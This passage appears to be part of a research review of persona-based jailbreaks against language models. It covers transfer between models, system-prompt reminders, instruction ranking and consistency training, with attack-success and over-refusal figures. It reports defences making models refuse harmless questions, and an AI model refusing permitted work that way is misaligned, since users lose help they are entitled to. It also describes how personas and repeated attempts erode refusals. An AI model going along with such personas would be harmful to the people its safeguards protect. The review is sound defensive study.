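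Across all 20 models, prediction was reliably good only for very similar pairs. Among models with at least 14 billion parameters, prediction improved fairly steadily as similarity rose. But only six models are that large, and three of them are 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama.

### Applying this to the searched personas

This account makes Llama's results less surprising. Angell and colleagues measure strength by harmful help, not by the absence of a refusal. They also use GPT-4o-mini as the judge, but they instruct it to treat a response with no specific useful information as a refusal, so a playful deflection would score 0.

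By a standard like that, the searched persona was a weak attack even on GPT-4o-mini, the model for which the search had found it. Its attack success rate on AdvBench was 5.0% on that model and 5.6% on Llama. With persuasion added, the rates were 68.1% and 80.5%. The persona alone therefore did little harm on either model, and the change in how the model declined was the effect that failed to transfer to Llama. The comparison is approximate because Zhang and colleagues used a simpler judge and one response instead of ten.

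Angell and colleagues encountered the same problem and warn about it. Weaker judges often classified a response as a successful jailbreak because it was not a refusal, even when it contained nothing harmful. This made attacks appear to transfer more than they did.

Similarity is harder to apply. It might explain why the persona from GPT-4o-mini reduced refusals so well on GPT-4o, which has the same developer, but calculating it requires access to a model's internal representations, and OpenAI does not publish the weights of either model. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B were among the 20 models, but neither was a source in the persona study.

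Angell and colleagues tested 33 attack methods in *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* and found that persona-style jailbreaks transfer far more often than ciphers. Only a few of the methods were personas, all written by hand, including an amoral adviser, an evil confidant and a supposed developer mode without restrictions. The finding therefore probably rests mainly on openly villainous characters, and it may not hold for whimsical ones that an automated search selected because models refused them less.

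### Making two models more alike

Similar models usually have other things in common, such as their developer and training data, so a correlation cannot show that similarity itself makes attacks transfer. Angell and colleagues tested this more directly in three imitation experiments. In each, they trained the source model on the target's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions and on 5,120 of the source model's own refusals of harmful requests. They included the refusals because further training can weaken a model's safeguards. The target never received a harmful request during this process.

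Similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42 after Qwen-2.5 14B was trained to imitate Gemma-2 27B, or from about 44 shared neighbours in 100 to about 59. In the other two pairs it rose by 0.10 to 0.12. These are large changes, given that similarity between any two models was rarely above 0.5. Strong jailbreaks transferred better after the training, at every cut-off used for strength. In every pair, adversarial strings from a new search on the source model also transferred better when the search was run after the training than before it.

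This is good evidence that an attacker can improve transfer by training a model on a target's harmless answers, but weaker evidence that similar representations are the reason, because the training may have changed other things about the source model that matter for jailbreaks. Similarity also rose sharply early in training and then levelled off, and the authors acknowledge that transfer did not improve in the same pattern. They suggest this is because they measured similarity at one layer, whereas a jailbreak's success depends on the whole model. They tried only three pairs, with one training setup, and the new attacks they searched for were strings of text, not personas.

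### Other evidence on transfer

Research on the internal workings of a single model partly explains why different attacks might share a weakness. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2026) derives an adjustment to a model's internal state from one class of jailbreaks, and finds that it also makes quite different classes less effective. Effective jailbreaks also noticeably weakened the model's internal signal that a request is harmful. The searched personas may do little harm alone because they leave this signal mostly intact, which would fit the example in which the model, still in character, says that identity theft is illegal. This is a conjecture, because Zhang and colleagues did not measure the signal.

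*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) also links the transfer of adversarial strings to changes in a model's internal activations, including how far a string pushes them away from a direction associated with refusal. This suggests that testers could also study personas by measuring this push on an open-weight model, which doesn't depend on how the response is worded.

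*Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* also argues that text attacks, such as personas, transfer readily because they work through an input that different models share. According to the paper, attacks on internal representations transfer only when those representations line up between models. The argument is mainly about why altered images that jailbreak one model seldom work on another, and it does not establish how much harm a transferred persona will do.

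Transfer is also often partial. Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, took prompts that three automated attacks had produced against large models and tried them on six small models with 125 million to 1 billion parameters. The results varied by attack and by small model. In a comparison of 20 responses to each prompt, many attack prompts produced harmful responses only some of the time, while harmless prompts almost never did. None of the three attacks searched for personas, but the pattern matters for any transferred attack, because a prompt that produces a harmful response one time in ten will usually seem to fail if it is tested only once.

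## Adding a safety instruction to the system prompt

The easiest defence to add against an attack persona is a sentence or two telling the model not to go along with it. A company can write or change this instruction at any time without access to the model's weights. Xie and colleagues proposed the best-known version, the self-reminder, in 2023 as a defence for ChatGPT. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) used a version for comparison in which a line before the user's message tells the model to be a responsible ChatGPT and avoid harmful or misleading content, and a line after the message repeats this. The study kept the name ChatGPT even though it tested other models.

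Researchers now use "self-reminder" for several defences. Some put the reminder in the system prompt instead of wrapping it around the user's message, and others have the model review its earlier responses. The system prompt should be the better place for a reminder, because models ought to follow it when it conflicts with the user's message. But *The Instruction Hierarchy* argued in 2024 that models often gave the two equal priority, and that this was one of the main weaknesses behind jailbreaks.

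### The searched personas with a defence in place

In *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts*, Zhang and colleagues tested three defences against the whimsical personas from their automated search. One was a short instruction at the start of the system prompt, telling the model that it is a helpful assistant, does not easily adopt a bad persona, and knows right from wrong. Another had GPT-4o paraphrase the persona before the target model received it. The last was a published template that tells the model to put safety first. Each model faced the persona that the search had found for it, and these are the refusal rates:

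| Condition | GPT-4o-mini, AdvBench | GPT-4o-mini, TrustLLM | GPT-4o, AdvBench | GPT-4o, TrustLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persona, no defence | 98.7% | 84.8% | 99.2% | 90.9% |
| Persona, no defence | 1.3% | 3.4% | 0.8% | 2.2% |
| Persona, instruction against bad personas | 5.0% | 6.9% | 48.5% | 18.8% |
| Persona, paraphrased | 30.2% | 22.4% | 26.7% | 23.3% |
| Persona, safety-first template | 18.5% | 26.6% | 16.2% | 11.2% |

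With the instruction against bad personas, GPT-4o-mini's refusals on AdvBench rose from about 7 to 26 out of 520, while GPT-4o's rose from about 4 to about 252.

The figures are easier to compare as shares of the refusals that the persona removed. Let RR(∅) be the refusal rate with no persona, RR(*p*) the rate with persona *p*, and RR_D(*p*) the rate with the persona and a defence *D*. Then

share recovered = [RR_D(*p*) − RR(*p*)] / [RR(∅) − RR(*p*)]

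A value of 0 means that the defence restored none of the lost refusals, and 1 means that it restored all of them. For the instruction on AdvBench, this gives

GPT-4o-mini: (5.0 − 1.3) / (98.7 − 1.3) ≈ 4%

GPT-4o: (48.5 − 0.8) / (99.2 − 0.8) ≈ 48%

On TrustLLM, the shares are about 4% and 19%.

The other defences varied less. Paraphrasing recovered between 23% and 30% of the lost refusals in all four tests, and the safety-first template between 10% and 29%. The instruction did best for GPT-4o on AdvBench, the template did best for GPT-4o-mini on TrustLLM, and paraphrasing did best in the other two tests. A developer who tested only one model on one set of requests could have recommended any of the three.

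Since paraphrasing helped, part of the personas' effect probably depended on their exact wording, which the search had selected. Paraphrasing is an awkward defence, though, because someone has to separate the persona from the rest of the prompt, and a company that wrote its own persona has no reason to reword it. It makes more sense for a service that lets users write their own characters.

### Different personas and equal rank

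The difference between 4% and 48% may come from the different personas used on the two models, rather than from GPT-4o being much better than GPT-4o-mini at following safety instructions. The GPT-4o-mini persona mainly sets a cheeky, self-mocking tone. The GPT-4o persona describes a wandering poet and requires the model to hide that it is a language model, which conflicts more directly with an instruction that calls the model a helpful assistant and warns it about personas. Zhang and colleagues had already tried the GPT-4o-mini persona on GPT-4o without a defence, and refusals fell to 1.5%. Repeating that test with the instruction would have helped to separate the two explanations.

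The cheerful joker and the poet are also not clearly bad personas, so a model could follow the instruction exactly and still play either one.

The order of the text may also have weakened the instruction. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) ranks instructions by source, with the system message first, then the developer, the user, and the output of tools. This ranking could not help here, because the instruction and the persona were both in the system prompt. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper on training models to rank instructions, gives a monitoring model the rule that when two instructions of equal rank conflict, the later one takes priority. The persona came after the safety instruction, so by that rule the model should follow the persona. The paper is newer than both GPT-4o models, and the rule may not describe how they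 behave, but putting the instruction after the persona would have been a simple and useful comparison.

The test therefore resembles an attack by someone who can add text to the system prompt below the company's own instructions. An ordinary user of a chat product would have to put the persona in the user message, where the safety instruction would outrank it.

### What the new refusals replaced

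Zhang and colleagues reported only refusal rates for the defended models, not attack success. On AdvBench, a defence could also prevent very little harm, because the judge had marked only about 5% of the undefended models' persona responses as harmful.

The instruction added about 248 refusals on GPT-4o. The undefended model had given about 23 harmful responses to the same requests, so at least 225 of the new refusals replaced responses the judge had marked harmless. If 8% of the responses marked harmless were actually harmful, as a manual check suggested, at least 185 of the new refusals would still have replaced harmless responses. In many of these cases, GPT-4o had probably been declining in character and now declined in plain words, which makes its behaviour more predictable but not much safer.

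Using attack success instead of refusals to calculate the share recovered would not help on AdvBench. The persona raised GPT-4o-mini's attack success by 0.2 percentage points, which is one response out of 520, so a single response could change the result from no recovery to full recovery.

TrustLLM would have been better for measuring harm, because the personas clearly raised attack success there. The most informative test would have combined the persona with persuasion, since the persona had added the most harm in that combination. Zhang and colleagues report no defence against it, so it is still unknown whether the instruction stops a persona from strengthening an attack that already works.

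They conclude that their personas are robust against common prompt-level defences. This is true of the personas' effect on refusals, since even GPT-4o with the instruction still refused fewer than half of the AdvBench requests. But the test may also overstate how well the instruction works, because the team reused the existing personas instead of searching for new ones with the instruction in the prompt. The original search took 40 rounds and 4.5 hours, so a second one would have been feasible. It might well have found personas that the instruction hardly affects, and new searches have defeated even defensive prompts produced by automated optimisation. The 48% is therefore probably too high an estimate of the refusals the instruction would recover against an attacker who knows about it.

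The study also leaves out two controls. It gives no refusal rates for the instruction without a persona, so some of the recovery on TrustLLM, where the models did not refuse everything to begin with, could come from the instruction making them more cautious in general. And it does not test whether a model with the instruction still plays harmless characters, which matters to any company that offers storytelling or AI companions.

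### Twenty prompts and a faulty judge

A self-reminder appears to work much better in a study that did report attack success. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) tested seven open-weight models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on five kinds of prompt, with 50 prompts of each kind. They tried four defences on two of the models, including a self-reminder, which is a system prompt that tells the model to refuse harmful requests whatever the framing, persona, encoding or hypothetical setting. Without the reminder, half of the attacks on Mistral-7B and 45% of those on Llama-3.1-8B counted as successful. With it, the rates were 10% and 5%.

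Each percentage comes from only 20 prompts. Ten used role-play, and ten obscured the request, for example with a cipher or unusual spelling. The reminder reduced the number of successful attacks by eight on each model. Chance alone is unlikely to produce a fall that large, but the margin of error is wide with only 20 prompts.

A more serious problem is that the researchers used a fixed rule to identify successful attacks. They counted a response as a refusal if it contained a phrase from a list or was shorter than 50 characters, and as a success otherwise.

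The phrases on the list had straight apostrophes, so if a model wrote "can't" with a curly apostrophe, the rule could miss the refusal and record a successful attack. Niloy and Rahaman found that this had happened in at least 80 of the 472 successes in their main experiment, 49 of them from Llama-3.1-8B and 31 from Llama-3.2-3B. Nearly half of the 102 successes recorded for Llama-3.1-8B were therefore refusals. The rule also counted as successes many confused responses from models that had failed to decode an obscured request.

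Such errors can make a useless defence look effective. Suppose the undefended model refuses a role-play prompt but writes the refusal with a curly apostrophe, so the rule records a successful attack. If the reminder then makes the model refuse in different words, or very briefly, the rule records a refusal. Measured attack success falls, although the model refused both times. Niloy and Rahaman do not report how often this happened in the defence test, and they describe the test's results as provisional.

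They also used a second judge, Microsoft's Phi-4, to assess the content of the responses, but only for undefended models. It rated 3 of 50 role-play responses from Llama-3.1-8B (6%) as at least partly harmful. At that rate, ten role-play prompts would produce fewer than one harmful response on average, so the reminder had almost no harmful responses to prevent. Any real improvement on this model probably came from the obscured requests, for which the rate was 60%.

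There was more harmful output for the reminder to reduce on Mistral-7B, where Phi-4 flagged harmful content in 62% of responses to role-play prompts. But Phi-4 also flagged harmful content in 46% of Mistral's responses to direct requests. With 50 prompts of each kind, chance could explain the 16-point difference. The fall in Mistral's harmful responses is therefore better evidence that a reminder can make a permissive model more cautious than that it protects a model against personas.

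The second judge, Phi-4, has weaknesses too. It received only the first 500 characters of each response, and it was one of the seven models in the study. In a preliminary check, a non-expert human labeller found much lower harm rates. Phi-4 also classified most of the harm as partial, and it rated only one of Llama-3.1-8B's 250 responses as fully harmful.

Niloy and Rahaman did not measure how often the self-reminder made the models refuse harmless requests, although they tested the other three defences on ten harmless prompts. Such refusals are a particular concern with an instruction to refuse harmful requests whatever the persona, because it may lead a model to treat any persona as suspicious.

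The same study tested paraphrasing, in which the target model rewrites the user's message before answering it. Measured attack success fell from 45% to 5% on Llama-3.1-8B but rose from 50% to 60% on Mistral-7B. The rise is a difference of two prompts and may be chance, but there is no sign that paraphrasing protected Mistral.

### Harm prevented and harmless questions refused

In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured attack success and over-refusal for 16 defences, including a self-reminder, paraphrasing and a safety-first instruction. They tested nine attacks on Llama-3.1-8B using 50 AdvBench requests, with GPT-5-mini as the judge and manual checks of its decisions. To measure over-refusal, they used 250 harmless questions from XSTest, a benchmark for exaggerated caution, and counted both partial and full refusals.

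| Defence on Llama-3.1-8B | Attack success, average of nine attacks | Attack success, nested fiction | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.00% | 42% | 8.0% |
| Self-reminder | 6.44% | 8% | 22.0% |
| Safety-first instruction | 6.22% | 12% | 17.6% |
| Paraphrasing | 0.67% | 0% | 33.2% |

DeepInception, a nested-fiction attack, places a request inside several layers of story and is probably the closest of the nine attacks to role-play. Out of 50 attempts, the self-reminder reduced its successes from 21 to 4. This result is much better evidence than a count of refusal phrases, because the judge looked for usable harmful help.

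The reminder also increased refusals of harmless questions from 20 to 55 out of 250. Paraphrasing stopped nearly every attack, but it quadrupled refusals of harmless questions and reduced the average helpfulness of the responses from 65% to 32%. On Qwen3.5-4B, a newer and smaller model, the self-reminder increased refusals of harmless questions only from 6 to 12.

Signal detection theory can separate an improvement in Llama's discernment, measured by *d′*, from a mere increase in caution. XSTest also contains 200 harmful prompts with no added attack. If every response the judge did not count as harmful is treated as a refusal, the reminder lowers Llama's *d′* on XSTest from about 3.4 to 2.8. Llama already handled 97.5% of the harmful prompts safely without the reminder, which left little room for improvement, and with it Llama refused more harmless questions. On Qwen, *d′* rises slightly,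 from about 3.8 to 4.0.

For Llama, the reminder therefore made ordinary use worse and attacks much less successful. Whether that is worth it depends on how often people attack the model and how much harm a successful attack does. A role-play service would also need to know how often the model refuses to play harmless characters, which XSTest does not measure.

A different safety prompt was much less effective against nested fiction. In *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, Hu and Hooi (2026) measured attack success on the 520 AdvBench requests by counting responses that contained no phrase from a refusal list and, separately, responses that GPT-4o-mini rated at least 7 out of 10 for harm.

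| Model | No refusal phrase, without → with safety prompt | Judged harmful, without → with safety prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.0% → 25.1% | 14.6% → 10.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.1% → 58.0% | 28.0% → 22.5% |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 60.0% → 57.0% | 25.7% → 21.3% |

On Qwen2.5-7B, the safety prompt seems to stop two-thirds of the successful attacks as measured by refusal phrases, but only about a quarter as measured by harm. With the prompt, about 275 more responses contain a refusal phrase, but only about 20 fewer are harmful. This is partly because the list of refusal phrases includes words such as "creativity" and "legally", which can appear in a story that contains no refusal. Hu and Hooi use the harm rating as their main measure because a defence can also add refusal phrases to a response.

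On Llama-3.1-8B, this safety prompt reduced judged harm from nested fiction by about a fifth, while the self-reminder tested by Mia and colleagues reduced it by about four-fifths. The wording of the instructions may explain part of the gap, but the studies also used different judges and numbers of requests. Hu and Hooi also tested what they call a self-reminder, which lowered Llama's rate to 14.1%. In their version, the model reflects on its previous responses and adds what it has learned to later prompts, so the result is little evidence of how well a fixed reminder works.

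### Models trained to rank instructions

The effect of a safety instruction also depends on how strongly the model was trained to follow the system prompt. Guo and colleagues compared OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini with GPT-5-Mini-R, a version with further training on simple conflicts between instructions. In one such conflict, a higher-ranking message requires a certain output format, and a lower-ranking message is meant to make the model break it. The researchers then put a safety specification in the system prompt and tested both models on difficult, safety-sensitive conversations like those ChatGPT receives.

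GPT-5-Mini-R with the specification was safer in every category than GPT-5-Mini with or without it. GPT-5-Mini-R also kept most of its helpfulness when given the specification. The paper's headline figure, a fall in unsafe behaviour from 6.6% to 0.7%, compares the two models, so it does not measure the instruction's effect on either model. The conversations are also not a test of attack personas.

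Guo and colleagues also tried repeating the higher-ranking instruction after the lower-ranking text, much as the second line of the 2023 self-reminder does. This made GPT-5-Mini more robust but slightly less capable. GPT-5-Mini-R gained little from this and other added safeguards, lost more capability, and in some cases became less robust. A reminder that helps one model may therefore be useless or harmful on a better-trained version of it.

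Other attacks show similar differences between models. In *Break Me If You Can* (2026), a safety-first instruction kept one attack's success rate below 35% on GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two Gemini models, but the rate stayed above 85% on GPT-4o and Mistral models. A reminder can also make an attack more successful, as it did for all three models on one benchmark in *Harmful Responses Are Jailbreak Templates* (2026).

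Guo and colleagues also tested how reliably models follow instructions under repeated attacks. They paid 127 workers, with bounties for success, to make models break simple rules such as never revealing a password. The workers could revise their attacks after each response. On GPT-5-Mini, only 1.5% of attempts succeeded, but the workers made about 33 attempts per task and got the model to break the rule in 36.2% of tasks. On GPT-5-Mini-R, they made about 52 attempts per task, of which 0.4% succeeded, and got the model to break the rule in 11.7% of tasks.

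These rules did not concern harmful content, so the percentages do not predict how often a persona would defeat a safety instruction. But they show how much an instruction's measured effectiveness can depend on the number of attempts, and Zhang and colleagues sent each request only once.

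## Training a model to ignore the persona

A safety instruction and an attack persona are both text in a prompt, so an attacker can write a persona that competes with the instruction. Developers can instead train the model so that a persona no longer changes whether it refuses. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B this way in *Disentangling Intent from Role*. Against personas from a separate search, the training reduced the average attack success rate from 60.1% to 5.4% on Qwen and from 30.2% to 5.2% on Llama. The team also had personas that were nearly twice as effective on the untrained Llama, but they report no attack success rate for the trained model against those.

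The general method is called consistency training. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and Kurzeja, 2025) uses it to train Gemini 2.5 Flash to respond to a prompt containing jailbreak text as it would without that text. The model's own answers serve as the targets, so developers do not need a fixed set of approved answers that could go out of date. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) also uses the refusal of a direct request as the target for a disguised version of that request.

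### The goal as a formula

Li and colleagues call their goal the structural separation hypothesis:

π(safe | *p*, *q*) ≈ π(safe | *q*), for every persona *p* and every harmful request *q*

Here π(safe | *q*) is the probability that the model responds safely to the direct request *q*, and π(safe | *p*, *q*) is the probability that it responds safely when the persona *p* accompanies the request. If the two are equal for every request, then ASR(*p*) = ASR(∅), and the persona adds no harm. The persona may still affect the style and organisation of a response.

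The hypothesis describes how an ideal model should behave, so it is really a training target. Meeting this target would not make a model safe, because a model that answers every harmful request, with or without a persona, also satisfies the formula. Training therefore has to preserve the model's refusals of direct harmful requests while removing the persona's effect.

### How the consistency loss works

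A loss is a number that training tries to reduce. To calculate this one, the model first receives a harmful request on its own. Its probabilities for the possible responses form the teacher distribution, *T*. The same model then receives the request with a persona, which gives the student distribution, *S*. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from one to the other, averaged over many personas and requests:

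D(*T* ‖ *S*) = Σ *T*(*y*) log [*T*(*y*) / *S*(*y*)]

The sum runs over the possible responses *y*. The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and large when the persona makes the teacher's usual responses unlikely.

Suppose a model can only refuse or comply. In this invented example, it refuses the direct request 98% of the time, but only 10% of the time when the request includes a persona. The divergence is about 2.16. If training raises the refusal rate under the persona to 90%, the divergence falls to about 0.05.

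Li and colleagues put *T* first, so the loss is high if the student rarely gives a response that the teacher often gives. They chose this order because, with *S* first, the student could reduce the loss by repeating one stock refusal, even if the teacher refuses in several ways. Their mathematical argument for the loss uses the other order, showing that the average of D(*S* ‖ *T*) is an upper limit on how much the persona reveals about the response. That limit does not carry over directly to the loss they used, although a value near zero in either order means that the two distributions are almost the same.

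The loss also has to be one-sided. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, analyse a symmetric penalty on the difference between two versions of a prompt. If *R*₁ is the model's risk on the version it handles well and *R*₂ its risk on the other, the gradient of the penalty is proportional to

(*R*₁ − *R*₂)(∇*R*₁ − ∇*R*₂)

Training can therefore shrink the difference by making *R*₁ worse. For a persona defence, this would mean teaching the model to answer harmful requests even without a persona. Both teams prevent this with a stop-gradient, which treats the better version as a constant in each training update. In the persona defence, the loss can then only move *S* towards *T*. The teacher comes from the model being trained rather than from a frozen copy of the original, so it still changes as other parts of the training change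 that model.

Copying the teacher helps only when the teacher behaves well, and *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) is about cases where it does not. This was probably a small problem here, because many of the training requests came from the PKU-SafeRLHF collection, and on requests from its test set, the untrained models responded harmfully only 1.5% (Qwen) and 0.7% (Llama) of the time.

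The loss is also broader than the stated goal, which concerns only whether a response is safe. The divergence compares whole responses, so it also penalises a refusal for being in character. Even so, in one published example, the trained Qwen still sounds a little like the gruff trickster it was told to play when it refuses to explain how to make a bomb and suggests building a model rocket.

### Preference training and ordinary fine-tuning

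The consistency loss does not tell the model which responses are safe, so Li and colleagues combined it with two established kinds of training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of responses to the same prompt *x*, where *y*₊ is safe and *y*₋ is harmful. For each pair, the loss is

L_DPO = −log σ(β log [π(*y*₊ | *x*) / π₀(*y*₊ | *x*)] − β log [π(*y*₋ | *x*) / π₀(*y*₋ | *x*)])

where π₀ is a fixed reference model, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β, here 0.1, controls how strongly the loss reacts. The loss falls when the safe response becomes more likely, relative to the reference model, and the harmful one less likely. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce good responses to harmless prompts, which should limit over-refusal and the loss of general ability. The full loss is

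L = L_DPO + 0.1 L_SFT + L_PIC

where L_PIC is the consistency loss.

The team found personas for training by running an automated search that keeps character descriptions which draw many harmful responses. The search resembles the genetic algorithm in *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts*, but it also credits a persona for the success of personas derived from it. The team selected 100 varied personas, each with an attack success rate of at least 60%.

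The training set had 35,000 examples. In 10,000 preference pairs, the prompt contained a persona, and the rejected response was a harmful one obtained with a persona during the search. Another 10,000 pairs had no persona in the prompt. The remaining 15,000 examples were for fine-tuning on harmless prompts. For a third of these, Qwen3-Max, a larger Alibaba model, rewrote the responses in the voice of a random persona, so that the model being trained would not learn to associate every persona with harm. Training took about three hours on four RTX 3090 graphics cards.

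### Results on the separate personas

The team tested the defence with personas based on personality types, which they describe as evolved on Qwen3-Max using the older genetic algorithm. They combined these with seven public sets of harmful prompts and used WildGuard, a safety classifier, as the judge. These are the average attack success rates:

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
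| None | 60.1% | 30.2% |
| DPO alone | 44.7% | 15.2% |
| SFT alone | 12.2% | 7.5% |
| DPO and SFT, no consistency loss | 9.9% | 7.2% |
| DPO, SFT and consistency loss | 5.4% | 5.2% |

Most of the improvement came from DPO and SFT, which together account for 50.2 points of the 54.7-point fall on Qwen and 23.0 of the 25.0 points on Llama. The consistency loss nearly halved the remaining harmful responses on Qwen, but its effect on Llama was smaller and less even. About two-thirds of the Llama gain came from one of the seven sets, and the rate of harmful responses rose slightly on two others. Li and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so some of the 2-point difference on Llama could come from randomness in training.

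Having the model check its own responses for harm, which needs no training, also worked fairly well on Llama. Attack success rates on the seven sets averaged 9.0%, although the paper gives the average as 8.0%. The same check left Qwen at 21.7%.

Three of the seven sets appear both with and without personas, so the results also allow a direct check of the formula. Two of them, WildGuardTest and HarmBench, are collections of harmful prompts. The third, DAN, consists of 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had used against chatbots, so its "direct" prompts already contain an attack.

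| Model and test set | Untrained, direct → with persona | Trained, direct → with persona |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, HarmBench | 12.5% → 63.3% | 6.5% → 5.3% |
| Qwen, WildGuardTest | 6.3% → 21.1% | 1.2% → 4.9% |
| Qwen, DAN | 32.9% → 47.5% | 14.0% → 17.6% |
| Llama, HarmBench | 12.5% → 25.5% | 7.5% → 6.5% |
| Llama, WildGuardTest | 2.6% → 12.9% | 1.1% → 3.8% |
| Llama, DAN | 13.3% → 41.0% | 3.2% → 13.3% |

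(For the untrained Qwen on direct HarmBench requests, the paper gives 12.5% in one place and 2.8% in another.)

The trained models meet the goal on HarmBench, where personas no longer add any harm. On WildGuardTest, personas still more than triple the harmful rate, though from a very low level. The largest remaining effect is on Llama, where adding a persona to the DAN jailbreak prompts raises the harmful rate by 10 points. In the earlier persona study, personas also did the most harm when combined with another attack.

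The averages probably also understate what a persistent attacker could achieve. On MaliciousInstruct, a set of 100 requests, nearly all the published rates are whole percentages, which suggests that the team sent each request once instead of trying it with many personas. If an attacker made ten independent attempts, each with a 5.2% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 41% of the time. Attempts on the same request are not independent, so the real figure would probably be lower, but could still be well above 5.2%.

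Li and colleagues used WildGuard to guide the search for training personas, filter the training data and score the final test, so its mistakes could also affect the results. If WildGuard misses some kinds of harmful response, the training could have taught the models to give those responses, and the final test would not show it. A second judge or a human check of the trained models' responses would have helped to rule this out.

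### What the training cost

The full method raised the average refusal rate on five sets of harmless prompts from 5.4% to 9.1% on Qwen and from 12.8% to 17.9% on Llama. Without the consistency loss, the rates were 11.4% and 18.5%, so the loss slightly reduced over-refusal. SFT alone made Qwen refuse 19.7% of harmless prompts. But on Llama, the full method led to more refusals than either DPO alone (16.2%) or SFT alone (15.8%).

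Llama's refusals rose most on harmless prompts from WildJailbreak, a dataset of synthetic prompts for safety training. They went from 12.9% to 21.9%, or from about 27 to 46 out of 210.

Llama's average score on five measures of general ability barely changed, going from 60.1% to 60.0%. Qwen's average fell from 65.0% to 62.9%, mostly because its score on AI2-ARC, a set of school science questions, fell from 66.9% to 59.3%. Qwen's two scores for following instructions also fell, by 1.1 and 1.9 points. Chance is unlikely to explain the 7.6-point fall on AI2-ARC, which has thousands of questions, though Li and colleagues describe the effect on general ability as negligible. The consistency loss did not cause that fall, because the versions trained with DPO or SFT alone both scored 59.6% on AI2-ARC.

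The team tested harmless role-play with CharacterEval, a Chinese-language benchmark that scores how well a model plays a character. Qwen's scores barely changed. Llama's fell on 11 of 12 measures, but never by more than 0.12, from starting scores between about 2 and 3.7. This is a small loss, especially since Liao, Wan and colleagues (2026) say in *Stay in Character, Stay Safe* that models which follow their personas more closely are commonly easier to jailbreak. A defence could therefore work by making the model worse at acting, but these scores suggest that this one mostly did not.

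Li and colleagues do not report how often the trained models refuse harmless requests sent with a persona. The role-play scores give some indirect evidence, because a model that often refused to play its characters would probably score badly. But the preference training paired attack personas only with harmful requests. The model could have learned to refuse any prompt with a trickster or criminal persona, even if the user only wants a recipe in that character's voice. Sending harmless requests with the attack personas would show whether this had happened.

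### Stronger personas from the same study

The personas in the defence test were a weak attack on Llama. Before training the models, Li and colleagues had run both their new search and the older genetic algorithm with each model as the target. They tested the resulting personas on the untrained models, using the same judge and nine sets of harmful prompts, including the seven from the defence test. Averaging the published rates for those seven gives a direct comparison:

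| Source of the personas | Untrained Qwen | Untrained Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Separate search, used to test the defence | 60.1% | 30.2% |
| Genetic algorithm run on the target itself | 66.7% | 54.7% |
| New search run on the target itself | 74.7% | 61.0% |

On Qwen, the separate personas were almost as effective as those the genetic algorithm had found on Qwen, and they did better on two of the seven sets. On Llama, they produced little more than half as much harm as the personas developed on Llama. The gap was widest on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests, where the separate personas succeeded 19.5% of the time and those developed on Llama 60.1%. On the DAN prompts, the two rates were almost the same (41.0% and 41.7%).

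The comparison does not isolate the effect of the target model, because the searches began with different characters. The separate search started from personality types, while the searches on Qwen and Llama started from 35 existing role-play prompts, so some of the difference on Llama could come from better starting material. The phrase "evolved on Qwen3-Max" is also ambiguous. Qwen3-Max wrote the new personas in all the searches, so the phrase may mean that it was also the target, or only that it was the writer. If it was the target, the pattern is what one would expect from the work by Angell and colleagues on model similarity, since Qwen3-Max and Qwen2.5 have the same developer.

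The attack's success rate on Llama fell from 30.2% to 5.2%, which is evidence that the defence works, but only against a fairly weak attack. If training blocked the same proportion of the stronger personas' successes, their rate would fall from 54.7% to about 9.5%. There is no reason to expect the same proportion, though, and the rate could be higher or lower.

Li and colleagues had a good reason not to use the personas from their new search in this test, because the training personas came from that search and the trained models had already seen some of them or similar ones. But they could have tested the trained Llama on the personas that the genetic algorithm had found on Llama, which were not in the training set and would not have required another search. These personas started from the same 35 role-play prompts as the training personas, so they would not have been entirely new to the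 model. They would still have been a useful second test, because they were known to work on Llama without the defence.

### No search against the finished models

An even better test would search for new personas with the trained model as the target. The paper reports no such search in its main text or appendices. This is surprising, because the paper describes the method as self-play over several rounds. In each round, the attacker is supposed to find stronger personas against the current model, and the defender then trains on them. But the paper doesn't give the number of rounds or any attack results from a later round. The training details describe one set of 100 personas and 546 training steps, about one pass through the 35,000 examples.

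The published evaluation therefore tests a transferred attack. It shows that the trained models resist many personas from a different search, not just those used in training, but it doesn't measure how hard it would be to find personas that still work. The team's own attack takes about five hours on four RTX 3090 cards, so rerunning it on each trained model would have been practical. If that search had failed, it would have been much stronger evidence for the defence than the figures of 5.4% and 5.2%. Any successful personas it found could have been used for further training.

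Every test also put the persona before the question in the user message, with the same line telling the model to answer in character. No test placed the persona in the system prompt, placed it after the question, or spread it over several messages.

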